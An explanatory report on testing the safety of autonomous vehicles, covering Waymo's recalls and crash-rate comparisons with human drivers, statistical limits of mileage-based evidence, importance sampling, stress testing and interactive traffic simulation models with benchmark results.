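Waymo began updating its software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, a copy of the regulator's record. In November it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that vehicles had again entered closed freeway lanes, and that some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The new failures may have had a different cause from those in Phoenix. But passing a replay of the known incidents shows only that a repair handles those incidents.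 To find out whether it handles the next one, a developer needs to test it on varied closures, with different signs, barriers and surrounding traffic. Each update also changes the program, so some earlier tests have to be run again.

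## Estimating crash rates from simulated and real miles

A vehicle's crash rate depends partly on how often each situation occurs on the road, so even tests that covered every situation would not be enough to determine it. A developer can count crashes over many miles of real driving, or calculate a rate from simulations.

### How many miles are enough

Suppose that crashes of a certain kind occur independently, at a constant average rate of λ per mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is then e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn = ln 20, or about 3. If the true rate were above 3/n, there would have been less than a 5% chance of driving n miles without a crash. After n miles without a crash, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If one crash occurs in those n miles, the limit rises to about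 4.7/n.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). US traffic at the time caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles (3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸)) without a death to show that it was no deadlier. One hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

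Measuring the death rate takes much longer than putting an upper limit on it. A count of k random events typically varies by about √k, so its relative error is about 1/√k. Estimating the rate to within ±20% with 95% confidence therefore requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the human death rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before selling their vehicles.

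### Waymo's record

Commercial fleets have since driven far more than any test fleet could. By June 2026, Waymo had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to the 275 million in the RAND calculation. The company compares its crash count with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
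|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's percentages and differences. The intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation on those counts. The intervals allow for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but treat the human rate as known, even though it is also uncertain.

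Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports NHTSA requires and includes them regardless of fault. The human rates come from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways. Because crash rates vary within a city, Waymo weights the human rates towards the neighbourhoods where its vehicles drive most. It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes for both its fleet and human drivers. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles with the number of human crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

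Drivers do not report every crash to the police. Waymo corrects for this by assuming that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and the reduction would shrink from 82% to 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for the other two outcomes.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, made an independent comparison using a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% met this test, even with doubtful cases included. Waymo's driverless vehicles had 64 crashes that met it in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. This was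 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 per million miles (95% interval 60–75%).

The two studies find almost the same reduction in injury crashes (81% and 82%), but from very different rates. Teoh and colleagues report 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo vehicles and 1.49 for human drivers, while Waymo's study reports 0.67 and 3.77. The difference is largest in San Francisco, where the human rate is 1.27 in one study and 6.71 in the other. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and Waymo weights its figure towards the streets where it operates. Both studies find a large overall reduction, but its size in a given city depends heavily on which human crash rate is used for comparison.

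Insurance claims provide another check that doesn't depend on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population, according to figures collected in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern assistance systems, the reductions were nearly as large, at 86% and 90%.

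The reductions differ by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's vehicles hit the car in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often, and the interval for the 40% figure just includes no difference.

About half of the Waymo vehicles in the IIHS sample were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes.

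Companies other than Waymo don't publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) could not give crash rates for them. Researchers can still compare the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for every company that files reports. A low share of intersection crashes suggests that a fleet handles intersections relatively well, but the fleet could still crash more often than people do.

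### What remains too rare to compare

Waymo does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, so it counts them together with serious injuries. In the IIHS data, Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, but at the human rate in those areas there would have been only about 1.1. A driver with that rate would have had a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes over the same distance. Over 271 million miles, the human rate implies about six fatal crashes, so the comparison would be inconclusive even if Waymo had only two.

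Some of the figures for individual cities are equally uncertain. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none there. In Los Angeles, 67.1 million miles without such a crash put the rate below 0.045 per million miles, well under the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, 8.6 million miles give an upper limit of 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22, so the record there is compatible with no improvement.

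The comparison covers only surface streets. Waymo has few freeway miles, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide in November 2026, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. The cities in the data also have little snow.

### What a software update does to the record

The rule of three assumes a constant rate, but Waymo's total pools miles from many versions of its software. Waymo argues that pooling is normal in vehicle safety research. Studies of automatic emergency braking often combine several manufacturers' systems, and splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part. Recent versions also strongly affect the pooled rate, because the fleet had driven only 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025 and more than a third of the total came from the first half of 2026.

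Pooled data are good evidence that the service has reduced crashes so far, but weaker evidence about how the next version will perform. In early 2026, the fleet drove about 17 million miles a month. If a new version drove for a month without a serious-injury crash, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.18 per million miles on its rate, only slightly below the human rate of 0.21. The company may have replaced that version by then.

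Averaging results across software versions can also hide a bad update. If one version had three times the usual rate of injury crashes and drove for a month, the pooled reduction would fall only from 82% to 80%. An analyst who looked at that month separately would see the problem, because there would be about 34 injury crashes instead of 11. But if the update had tripled only the rate of serious-injury crashes, the expected number for the month would rise from 0.2 to 0.6, too small an increase to distinguish from chance.

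### From situations to a rate

Simulation lets a developer test a version of its driving software before anyone rides in a car that uses it. Waymo simulated fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had initiated them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These percentages are not crash rates, because the simulated set doesn't include crashes that only an automated vehicle would have.

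To calculate a rate, the developer has to include ordinary situations and know their exposure, meaning how often each one occurs per mile. If situation i occurs eᵢ times per mile and the vehicle crashes in it with probability pᵢ, the crash rate is

R = e₁p₁ + e₂p₂ + e₃p₃ + …

Take the yield sign, and suppose that the vehicle meets an approaching car there once every 20 miles, or 50,000 times per million miles. The other driver is inattentive in 2% of these encounters. With invented crash probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

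| Approaching driver | Encounters per million miles | Crash probability per encounter | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 49,000 | 0.0000002 | 0.0098 |
| Inattentive | 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.0400 |
| All | 50,000 | about 0.000001 | 0.0498 |

The simplest way to estimate the crash probability is to simulate encounters drawn at random, with each type as frequent as in real traffic, and count the crashes. The relative error is again about 1/√k for k crashes, so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 crashes. At one crash per million encounters, that means about 100 million runs. If each run simulates twenty seconds of traffic, a single computer running in real time would need about 63 years.

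### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces this number by simulating dangerous encounters more often than they really occur, then correcting for the difference. Let x stand for everything random about an encounter, such as the other car's speed and its driver's reaction time. Let p(x) be the probability of x in real traffic, and let C(x) be 1 if the vehicle crashes and 0 if it doesn't. The crash probability is the sum of p(x)·C(x) over all possible encounters. Multiplying and dividing each term by another probability q(x) changes nothing:

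P = Σ p(x)·C(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · C(x)

The right-hand side is an average over encounters drawn from q, so the tester can draw from q as long as each crash counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. If q makes an encounter a thousand times more common than in reality, a crash in that encounter counts as one thousandth of a crash.

Suppose, for example, that crashes happen only when the other driver fails to brake at all. This occurs in one encounter in 100,000, and one in ten of these ends in a crash, so the true probability is again one in a million. The tester makes the other driver fail to brake in half of all runs, so each crash has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. In 2,000 runs, about 1,000 include a driver who doesn't brake, and about 100 end in a crash. The estimate is 100 × 0.00002/2,000, or one in a million, with a relative error of about 10% from 2,000 runs instead of 100 million.

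The estimate can be badly wrong if q misses a way of crashing. Suppose the vehicle also sometimes pulls out in front of drivers who would have braked normally, and these crashes raise the true probability from one to two in a million. The tester doesn't know about this fault and still gives ordinary drivers half of the runs, so any crash with an ordinary driver has a weight of about 2. About 999 times out of 1,000, none of these crashes appears in 2,000 runs. The estimate then stays near one in a million, half the true value, and its calculated error is still only 10%. About one time in 1,000, a crash does appear and adds 2/2,000 to the estimate, which jumps to about one in a thousand, 500 times too high.

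The estimate is still correct on average, but a tester who runs it once will almost certainly get a figure that is too low. If q excludes some kinds of crash, the estimate is also too low on average. A few crashes with very large weights are a warning sign, but testers can see it only after such a crash has occurred. A safer choice of q keeps a substantial share of ordinary traffic but requires more runs.

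### Adaptive stress testing

To choose q well, the tester needs some idea of how the vehicle is likely to fail. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, searches for the most probable failure. A program controls the random parts of the simulation at each step, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements. It receives a reward for causing a crash and loses points for every improbable step. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2018) applied this method to a vehicle approaching a crosswalk. Their learning program found failures that were more probable than those found by a tree search, and it used fewer simulation runs.

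Adaptive stress testing ranks a crash in which a pedestrian steps out a little early above one in which a pedestrian sprints, stops and reverses with perfect timing. The first is more useful to an engineer deciding what to fix, though the second would also count as a result in ordinary falsification.

A search for the most likely failure doesn't produce a crash rate, because the rate is a sum over all the ways of crashing. Suppose one fault can lead to four similar failures, each with a probability of about one in 100 million, and another can lead to a thousand, each with a probability of about one in a billion. The second fault causes about 25 times as many crashes, but the search would return a failure from the first. A tester who wants a rate can use the failures found by the search as a starting point for importance sampling.

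### Teaching the traffic when to be dangerous

The yield-sign example involved only one choice, whether the other driver brakes, but in continuous traffic dozens of road users make choices many times a second, and the tester cannot work out a good q by hand. Feng, Sun and colleagues (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023) trained a neural network to choose q. The network sets when a surrounding vehicle should make a dangerous manoeuvre and with what probability, and importance weights correct the final estimate.

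Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, normally works poorly here because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and gives the program nothing to learn from. The researchers removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones. They tested the method in simulation and with a real automated car driving among virtual vehicles on a highway track and an urban track.

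The researchers reported that their method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than plain sampling of the same simulated traffic, measured by how much testing each needed to reach a given statistical precision. The speed-up shows that the method can reproduce the model's crash rate with much less testing, but not whether that rate matches the one on public roads.

Some of the same researchers built the method into an open simulator, *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which adds dangerous events to a model of normal traffic. Each event has a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For example, a driver who comes within 20 metres of a car that is at least 5 m/s slower may fail to brake. The developers adjust the probabilities so that the simulated crash rate matches real crash statistics.

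They used it to test Autoware, one of the open-source driving programs that Li and colleagues had examined. In one crash, another vehicle cut in and Autoware braked to a stop. It then set off so slowly that the car behind ran into it.

After about 6,000 runs, Sun and colleagues estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, or one every 240 miles. They gave Autoware the true positions of other road users, so the estimate excludes perception errors. At that rate, plain sampling would produce 100 crashes in about 24,000 simulated miles. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well the method works for vehicles that rarely crash, the kind it is meant for.

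They also put Autoware's crash rate at about 2,000 times that of an average human driver, which they give as 1.86 crashes per million miles. That is close to the national figure of 1.9 crashes per million miles, whereas Waymo gives 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles from the same national data. If the 1.86 figure counts crashes rather than crashed vehicles, the like-for-like ratio is nearer 1,300. Autoware's planner does very badly either way, but the same mistake would matter a great deal for a vehicle with a crash rate close to the human one.

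### What a simulated rate depends on

More runs reduce only the random error. A simulated crash rate is also wrong if any of three premises fails:

1. The exposure is correct. Each situation occurs as often in the calculation as on the roads where the vehicle will drive.
2. The other road users behave as people would.
3. The simulator correctly reproduces the vehicle, its sensors and the physics.

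The second premise is especially hard to meet because crashes depend on unusual behaviour. Rahmani and colleagues note that traditional rule-based models capture important features of overall traffic but are poor at reproducing how much individual drivers vary. A model can therefore match average speeds and gaps well but include too few drivers who react very late.

The yield-sign table shows how much one such assumption can matter. Suppose that the developer assumes 1% of approaching drivers are inattentive, instead of 2%. There are now 49,500 encounters with attentive drivers and 500 with inattentive ones, and the rate is

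49,500 × 0.0000002 + 500 × 0.00004 = 0.0299 crashes per million miles

This is 40% lower than the original 0.0498. If the developer had set a limit of 0.04, the same software would fail under the first assumption and pass under the second. A hundred million runs would give either result with a random error of little more than 10%, but that narrow interval would leave out the most important uncertainty, which comes from the choice of assumption. The developer can at least publish results for several plausible values.

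Matching the simulation to human crash statistics, as TeraSim does, limits such errors but does not remove them, because many combinations of assumptions produce the same number of human crashes. For example, inattention could be common and usually harmless, or rare and usually disastrous. An automated vehicle might handle the first kind of traffic well and the second badly.

### Comparing predictions with the road

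The most direct test of a simulated crash rate would be to publish it before a vehicle is released and compare it with the rate later observed on the road. No published study appears to do this for a driverless fleet.

An early Waymo study, *Waymo public road safety performance data* by Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, examined 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, mostly with a trained person at the wheel. Whenever that person took over, Waymo simulated what would have happened otherwise. The study predicted 47 contacts without a human driver, of which 18 had actually occurred and 29 were simulated. Comparing that prediction with Waymo's later driverless record would be difficult because both the software and the service area have changed considerably.

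Even a well-planned comparison would have limited precision for serious crashes. If a simulation predicted 0.05 merging crashes per million miles, a fleet should have about five in 100 million miles. But observing five would be compatible with any true rate from about 0.016 to 0.12 per million miles. The comparison could detect a tenfold error in the simulator, but not the 40% error from the wrong share of inattentive drivers. Minor contacts are much more common and would allow a more precise test, although a simulator that predicts them accurately may still be wrong about high-speed crashes.

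## Interactive scenarios: simulating road users who respond to each other

A simulated crash rate depends on how other road users behave, and they are hardest to model when they respond to the vehicle under test. In an interaction, at least two road users adjust to each other, so a tester can't fix either one's path before the run starts. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Scenarios Strategy Modeling and Simulation for Automated Driving Testing*, give three conditions for the kind of interaction that happens at junctions: the two paths meet at a conflict point, the drivers work out step by step who goes first, and both end up accepting the same order.

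Road users interact only when each adjusts to the other. Two cars side by side on a motorway may be two metres apart, but if both stay in their lanes, neither has to adjust, so they are not interacting. A car that slows behind a lorry is not interacting with it either, because the lorry driver carries on as before.

Researchers who search recordings for interactions have to use measures that only approximate this definition. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) scores scenes partly by how many other paths cross the vehicle's own, how often the time-to-collision falls below three seconds, and how many road users are within 40 m. A queue at a red light gets points for the number of road users nearby, even though they are not negotiating with each other.

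### How drivers settle who goes first

At a yield sign, the driver with priority may still slow down to let the other vehicle in or speed up to close the gap, and the choice can depend on how that vehicle approaches.

In an unprotected left turn, a driver has no green arrow and must cross oncoming traffic that hasn't been stopped. Sun and his co-authors extracted 130 such encounters from recordings of a Shanghai junction in the evening rush hour. In one, a turning car and an oncoming car were on course to reach the point where their paths crossed at the same moment. The turning car kept accelerating, though more and more gently. The oncoming driver had priority but yielded, slowing until the two cars were no longer in conflict.

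At a four-way stop, every driver has to stop, and the usual American rule is that the first to arrive goes first. If two arrive together, the driver on the left gives way to the one on the right. If four arrive together, each has another car on the right, so under this rule all four have to wait until somebody breaks the tie.

Drivers negotiate mainly through speed, position and timing. A driver can offer a gap by slowing early or claim it by holding a steady speed. Creeping over the line shows an intention to go, while pausing for a second invites the other driver to go first. Drivers also wave or flash their headlights, although a flash can mean either "go ahead" or "I'm coming through". A simulator that gives the planner only positions and speeds can't represent waves or flashes, and many traffic recordings don't contain them.

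An automated vehicle that always yields can get stuck at a junction. If it waits for a six-second gap and a car passes on the main road every four seconds, it will stay there until the traffic thins out, whereas a human driver might creep forward until somebody slows down. Excessive caution can also cause crashes. Sun and his co-authors cite an analysis of California crash reports from 2015 to 2020 and write that human drivers were always at fault, but often because they didn't expect the automated vehicle to be so cautious.

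### A two-car game

A small game shows why these encounters are hard to test. Two cars reach a junction at the same time, and each driver decides whether to go or yield without knowing what the other will do. The table gives invented payoffs for one driver, and the other driver's are the same.

| | Other car goes | Other car yields |
|---|---|---|
| Go | −100 | +1 |
| Yield | −1 | −2 |

A driver does better to yield if the other car is certain to go, and to go if the other car is certain to yield. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, meaning that neither driver would gain by switching alone. In each, one car goes and the other yields. The payoffs don't determine which outcome occurs. A yield sign usually does, but at the four-way stop the drivers may have to settle it themselves.

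There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each driver goes with probability q. A driver is willing to choose at random only if going and yielding pay the same on average:

−100q + 1·(1 − q) = −1·q − 2·(1 − q)

This gives q = 3/102, or about 3%. Both cars then wait in 94% of encounters, exactly one goes in about 6%, and both go in about one in 1,160. Each driver's average payoff is −1.97, which is worse than always being the one who yields. This equilibrium is also unstable, because if one driver becomes slightly less likely to go, the other does better by going every time.

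A test with a scripted car covers only one of the stable outcomes. A vehicle that always yields will pass the test if the other car is scripted to go, and one that always goes will pass if the other car is scripted to yield. Running both scripts would reveal both faults, but it wouldn't show how a vehicle responds to a driver who hasn't decided yet. Such a driver might slow down, see the vehicle hesitate, and speed up again.

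### Why log replay fails

A replayed car follows a script taken from a recording, so it doesn't react to the vehicle under test. Suppose that in the recording, a human merged at a yield sign and the driver on the main road braked to make room. If the vehicle under test waits instead, the replayed car still brakes and may open a gap that would not exist on a real road. If the recorded human waited but the vehicle under test pulls out, the replayed car drives straight into it.

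Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, measured the effect with four end-to-end planners in scenes reconstructed from real drives. The planners drove the same episodes in two kinds of traffic. In the first, the other cars replayed the recording. In the second, they followed their recorded paths and speeds but braked for anything in the way.

With replay, 195 of 656 episodes ended in a collision that was not the planner's fault, compared with nine in responsive traffic. Almost all of the 195 were rear-end collisions, and only 6% followed hard braking by the vehicle under test. In most cases, a replayed car drove into a vehicle that had departed from the recording. Collisions that were the planner's fault rose from 113 with replay to 139 in responsive traffic, an increase that could be due to chance. The ranking of the planners did not change, so replay was misleading mainly about why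 they crashed.

The effect is larger when the vehicle departs from the recording in a way that affects others. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,636 scenarios in which the vehicle turns a different way, takes a different position or drives at a different speed than in the recording. With replayed traffic, 83% of these scenarios ended in a collision. The researchers chose the scenarios to create conflicts, so this is not a typical failure rate for replay. They also checked that the other road users could reasonably have avoided those conflicts.

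A person can drive the other car in the simulation, as in *CommonRoad-Game* (2026), but not for millions of runs. Tests on that scale need software that responds to the automated vehicle.

### Car-following rules

The most common such program is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead. Its acceleration is

dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

with the desired gap

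s\* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2√(a·b))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed its driver wants, s the gap to the vehicle ahead, and Δv how fast the car is closing that gap. The constants are the maximum acceleration a, comfortable braking b, the minimum gap s₀, the driver's preferred time gap T, and an exponent δ, usually 4. On an empty road, the car accelerates until it reaches v₀. When the gap is smaller than s\*, the last term makes the car brake.

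The running example shows a weakness of the formula, which doesn't respond to a merging vehicle until it is in the lane. The approaching car travels at its desired speed of 50 km/h while the vehicle under test pulls out from the yield sign. The approaching car's acceleration stays at zero until the other vehicle enters its lane at 23 km/h, 21 m ahead of it. With a = 2 m/s², b = 3 m/s², s₀ = 2 m and T = 1.5 s, the desired gap is then 44 m, and the formula gives a deceleration of about 9 m/s². An attentive human driver would probably have seen the vehicle start to move and slowed down earlier.

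This is a general problem with car-following rules. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, point out that IDM cars ignore vehicles in adjacent lanes, so they don't react when one tries to move into their lane, and then brake too hard if it merges anyway. A planner can exploit this by forcing its way in.

The IDM also has no rule for crossing traffic. To use it for left turns, Sun and his co-authors projected both cars onto an imaginary common lane through the conflict point, so that the car further back follows the other. That car then has to give way, whereas in real traffic it sometimes goes first.

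### Behaviour trees

Testers often need another car to create a particular situation, such as cutting in 5 m ahead of the vehicle under test. Queiroz, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A Driver-Vehicle Model for ADS Scenario-based Testing*, built a simulated driver for this purpose. A behaviour tree, a branching set of conditions and actions, selects the manoeuvre. For a cut-in, it keeps the car in its lane until the gap to the vehicle under test is about 5 m, then triggers a lane change that should end with the car 5 m ahead of that vehicle and travelling 3 m/s slower.

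A trajectory planner then works out how to carry out the order. It generates many possible paths, discards those that would cause a collision or exceed the limits of a real car, and selects the one with the best balance of comfort, progress and distance from others. It replans three times a second, so the car can adapt if the vehicle under test speeds up or slows down. Testers can make a cut-in more dangerous by reducing the weight given to distance.

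Queiroz and his co-authors used behaviour trees to try to reproduce 18 types of pre-crash situation from an NHTSA catalogue. In 14 of them, the other car's path or speed has to depend on what the vehicle under test does, so building them from fixed trajectories is impractical. The behaviour trees reproduced all 18 types, except for one variant in which a parked car makes a U-turn.

The researchers also replaced 100 recorded vehicles at a Canadian junction with their model, one at a time. With standard settings, the simulated vehicle was on average 4.27 m from the real one at the same moment. Adjusting the settings to each driver's own recording reduced the average to 1.24 m. This shows that the model can imitate a driver whose recording is available, but does not show whether it can predict other drivers.

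A behaviour tree is easy to read and control, but someone has to write every behaviour into it. The standard tree could not reproduce the behaviour of one recorded driver, who accelerated hard at a green light and then slowed for no apparent reason.

### Drivers who anticipate each other

Game-theoretic models make each simulated driver consider how the other will respond. Researchers had proposed such models for testing automated vehicles by 2017. Sun and colleagues developed theirs, which simulates left turns, at Tongji University in Shanghai. Each driver chooses the path with the highest value of

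U = cos θ · (own benefit) + sin θ · (shared benefit)

A driver's own benefit comes from making progress and staying near the centre of the lane. The shared benefit increases with the smallest distance between the cars. The angle θ describes how the driver weighs the two benefits. At 0° the driver is entirely selfish, and at 45° both benefits count equally.

To find the paths, the program holds one car's path fixed and calculates the other car's best response, then does the reverse, and repeats this until neither path changes. The result is an equilibrium like those in the two-car game, but for complete paths. If there are two equilibria, the program returns only one, and which one it returns can depend on where the calculation starts.

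To estimate θ for a recorded driver, the researchers simulated the encounter with many values of θ and gave more weight to those that produced paths close to the real one. When the turning driver gave way, most oncoming drivers had values near zero. The turning drivers who went first fell into two groups, one cooperative and one competitive.

The model's paths were on average 42.8% more accurate than those of the IDM. The average error fell from 2.60 m to 1.82 m for the turning car, and from 3.89 m to 1.73 m for the oncoming one. The improvement in predicting who went first was much smaller, with the model correct in 82.8% of encounters and the IDM in 78.0%. The comparison favours the new model in one respect, because its values of θ came from the same encounters it had to reproduce, but the IDM was given the recorded shape of each path.

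The researchers then replaced one of the two drivers with a planner from the Apollo driving platform, using encounters in which the human making the turn had gone first. The planner had 39 severe conflicts with the game-theoretic driver, 31 with the IDM and 20 with replay. The researchers counted a conflict as severe if the expected time between one car leaving the conflict area and the other entering it fell below 0.7 seconds.

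The paper says the model reproduced 25.8% more severe conflicts, an increase from 31 to 39. But a higher count doesn't show that the model is more realistic, because nobody knows how many such conflicts the planner would have had with real drivers. The planner failed to find a workable path more often with the game-theoretic driver than with the IDM when it was turning left (37.2% of tests compared with 9.6%), but less often when it was going straight (2.1% compared with 7.4%).

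### Models that learn from recordings

Newer models learn how to respond from large collections of recorded traffic. One of the best known, SMART, won a 2024 competition for realistic simulated traffic. It divides driving into half-second movements and matches each one to a motion token, an entry in a fixed vocabulary. It predicts the next token for every road user from the map and everyone's recent movements, much as a language model predicts the next word. The simulator carries out that half-second of movement, and then SMART predicts the next tokens.

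Cars controlled by SMART can change lanes, make room for others and react to vehicles beside them without a programmer writing a rule for each case. Hagedorn and his co-authors built it into nuPlan, a widely used planning benchmark based on recorded city driving. To make runs repeatable, they always chose the most probable token, which removes some of the variety the model has learned. If it assigns a 60% probability to a driver yielding at a junction, the simulated driver yields every time, so a test again covers only one outcome of the two-car game.

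Another type, the diffusion model, starts with random noise and gradually refines it into paths for several road users. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses one to control the cars that interact most with the vehicle under test, while the rest replay their recordings. The rate of collisions with the vehicle under test was 1.45%, compared with 2.33% for IDM traffic. But the cars controlled by the diffusion model hit each other more often, at a rate of 0.44% compared with 0.17%.

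The main weakness of these models is that recordings show only how people responded to other people. If an automated vehicle stops where no human would, the model has to extrapolate. A model has counterfactual validity if its road users still respond as people would in such situations. A model can closely match ordinary traffic without having this property.

Pedestrians have received less attention. In the benchmark by Distelzweig et al., pedestrians and cyclists still replay their recorded movements. AETHER models when a pedestrian steps into the road. The probability of stepping out during a short time Δt is 1 − e^(−λΔt), where λ depends on the gap to the approaching vehicle, whether that vehicle is yielding, how long the pedestrian has waited, and a few other factors.

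In tests, these pedestrians stepped out earlier in 92% of cases when the vehicle yielded, whereas pedestrians with a scripted trigger never did. But yielding was so rare in the recordings that the researchers had to set the strength of its effect themselves. The 92% figure therefore partly reflects their assumption about how strongly pedestrians respond to yielding.

### Self-play

Self-play needs no recorded behaviour. A program controls every car in the simulation and learns by trial and error. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) use a simple reward in which each car gains 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. Over many runs, the program learns to give way because collisions lose points.

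They may also learn conventions that people don't share. In the two-car game, two copies of a program could learn to always let the car from the north go first. They would never crash into each other, but a human driver from the east would not know the rule.

Wang and his co-authors reduce this risk by starting with a program that has learned from human drivers and penalising changes to its behaviour during self-play. They took a program trained on driving in Boston and adapted it to Singapore, where people drive on the left, using Singapore's road map, speed limits and traffic density but no recordings of drivers there. The share of simulated trips that reached their destination rose from 42% to over 90%, and the paths became more like those of Singapore drivers.

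Self-play can also produce different driving styles. Distelzweig and his co-authors vary the rewards during training and give the program the current reward settings as input. They can then change those settings to make the program drive aggressively, normally or cautiously without retraining it.

### The same planners in different traffic

Replacing replayed traffic with IDM traffic sometimes makes little difference to a planner's score. On nuPlan's standard test set, *CaRL* (2025) reports that a planner trained by reinforcement learning scores 93.9 out of 100 with replay and 93.1 with the IDM. *MDG* (2025) reports 92.8 and 92.1 for PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that simulates 15 variations of car-following and picks the best. But Distelzweig and his co-authors show that simple lane-following with collision checks does well on this test set, so the set contains few situations where other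 drivers' responses matter.

Learned traffic makes a larger difference to planners' scores. Hagedorn et al. tested 14 planners with SMART, a learned traffic model, in place of the IDM, and nearly all the scores fell. Many planners still did better in lane changes and turns, because other cars now made room for them. In the hardest lane-change scenarios, the learned planners failed abruptly, while the rule-based ones maintained reasonable basic behaviour.

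Peng and his co-authors found a different pattern with their diffusion model. These are some of their scores on a set of difficult nuPlan scenarios:

| Planner | Type | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules with some learning | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion-Planner | Learned | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| IDM | Rules | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| PlanTF | Learned | 60.3 | 73.4 |
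| Recorded human path | – | 68.8 | 85.9 |

PDM-Hybrid ranked first of the eight planners in IDM traffic but third in learned traffic, while PlanTF rose from fifth to second. The last row shows a serious problem with IDM traffic. The vehicle in that row repeats what a human driver did on a real road, but it scores only 68.8 because the traffic around it no longer behaves as it did during the original drive.

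Learned traffic may instead favour planners that imitate people. Peng's diffusion model learned from human driving, and the cars it doesn't control repeat their recordings, so a planner that stays close to the recorded human path will fit in well. The scoring can add to this advantage. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) finds that parts of the nuPlan score penalise any departure from the human's path, even if the driving is good, and argues that this partly explains the changes in both studies.

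Distelzweig and colleagues compared more kinds of traffic, using 1,000 scenes selected because road users interact in them. A planner scores zero in any scene where it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its destination.

| Planner | IDM | Self-play | SMART | Replay | Aggressive | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 15 | 21 | 16 | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| PDM-Closed | 24 | 29 | 30 | 21 | 21 | 8 |
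| SMART | 28 | 34 | 37 | 38 | 24 | 10 |
| Self-play | 45 | 59 | 47 | 37 | 46 | 40 |
| PDM-Closed with self-play | 57 | 74 | 63 | 52 | 53 | 39 |

The self-play planner scored 59 among cars trained in the same way, but 45 in IDM traffic and 47 in SMART traffic. The researchers conclude that it had adapted too closely to the cars it trained with. When used as a planner, SMART got its highest score in replayed traffic, about the same as the self-play planner's score there. In IDM traffic, SMART scored 17 points lower than the self-play planner.

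A planner's score therefore means little unless the developer also states which simulated traffic the planner was tested in. Two simulators are easier to compare if both use the same simulated drivers. In *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture*, Geller, Becker and colleagues (2026) showed that this is technically possible by connecting one driver model to three simulators through standard interfaces. The model behaved consistently in all three.

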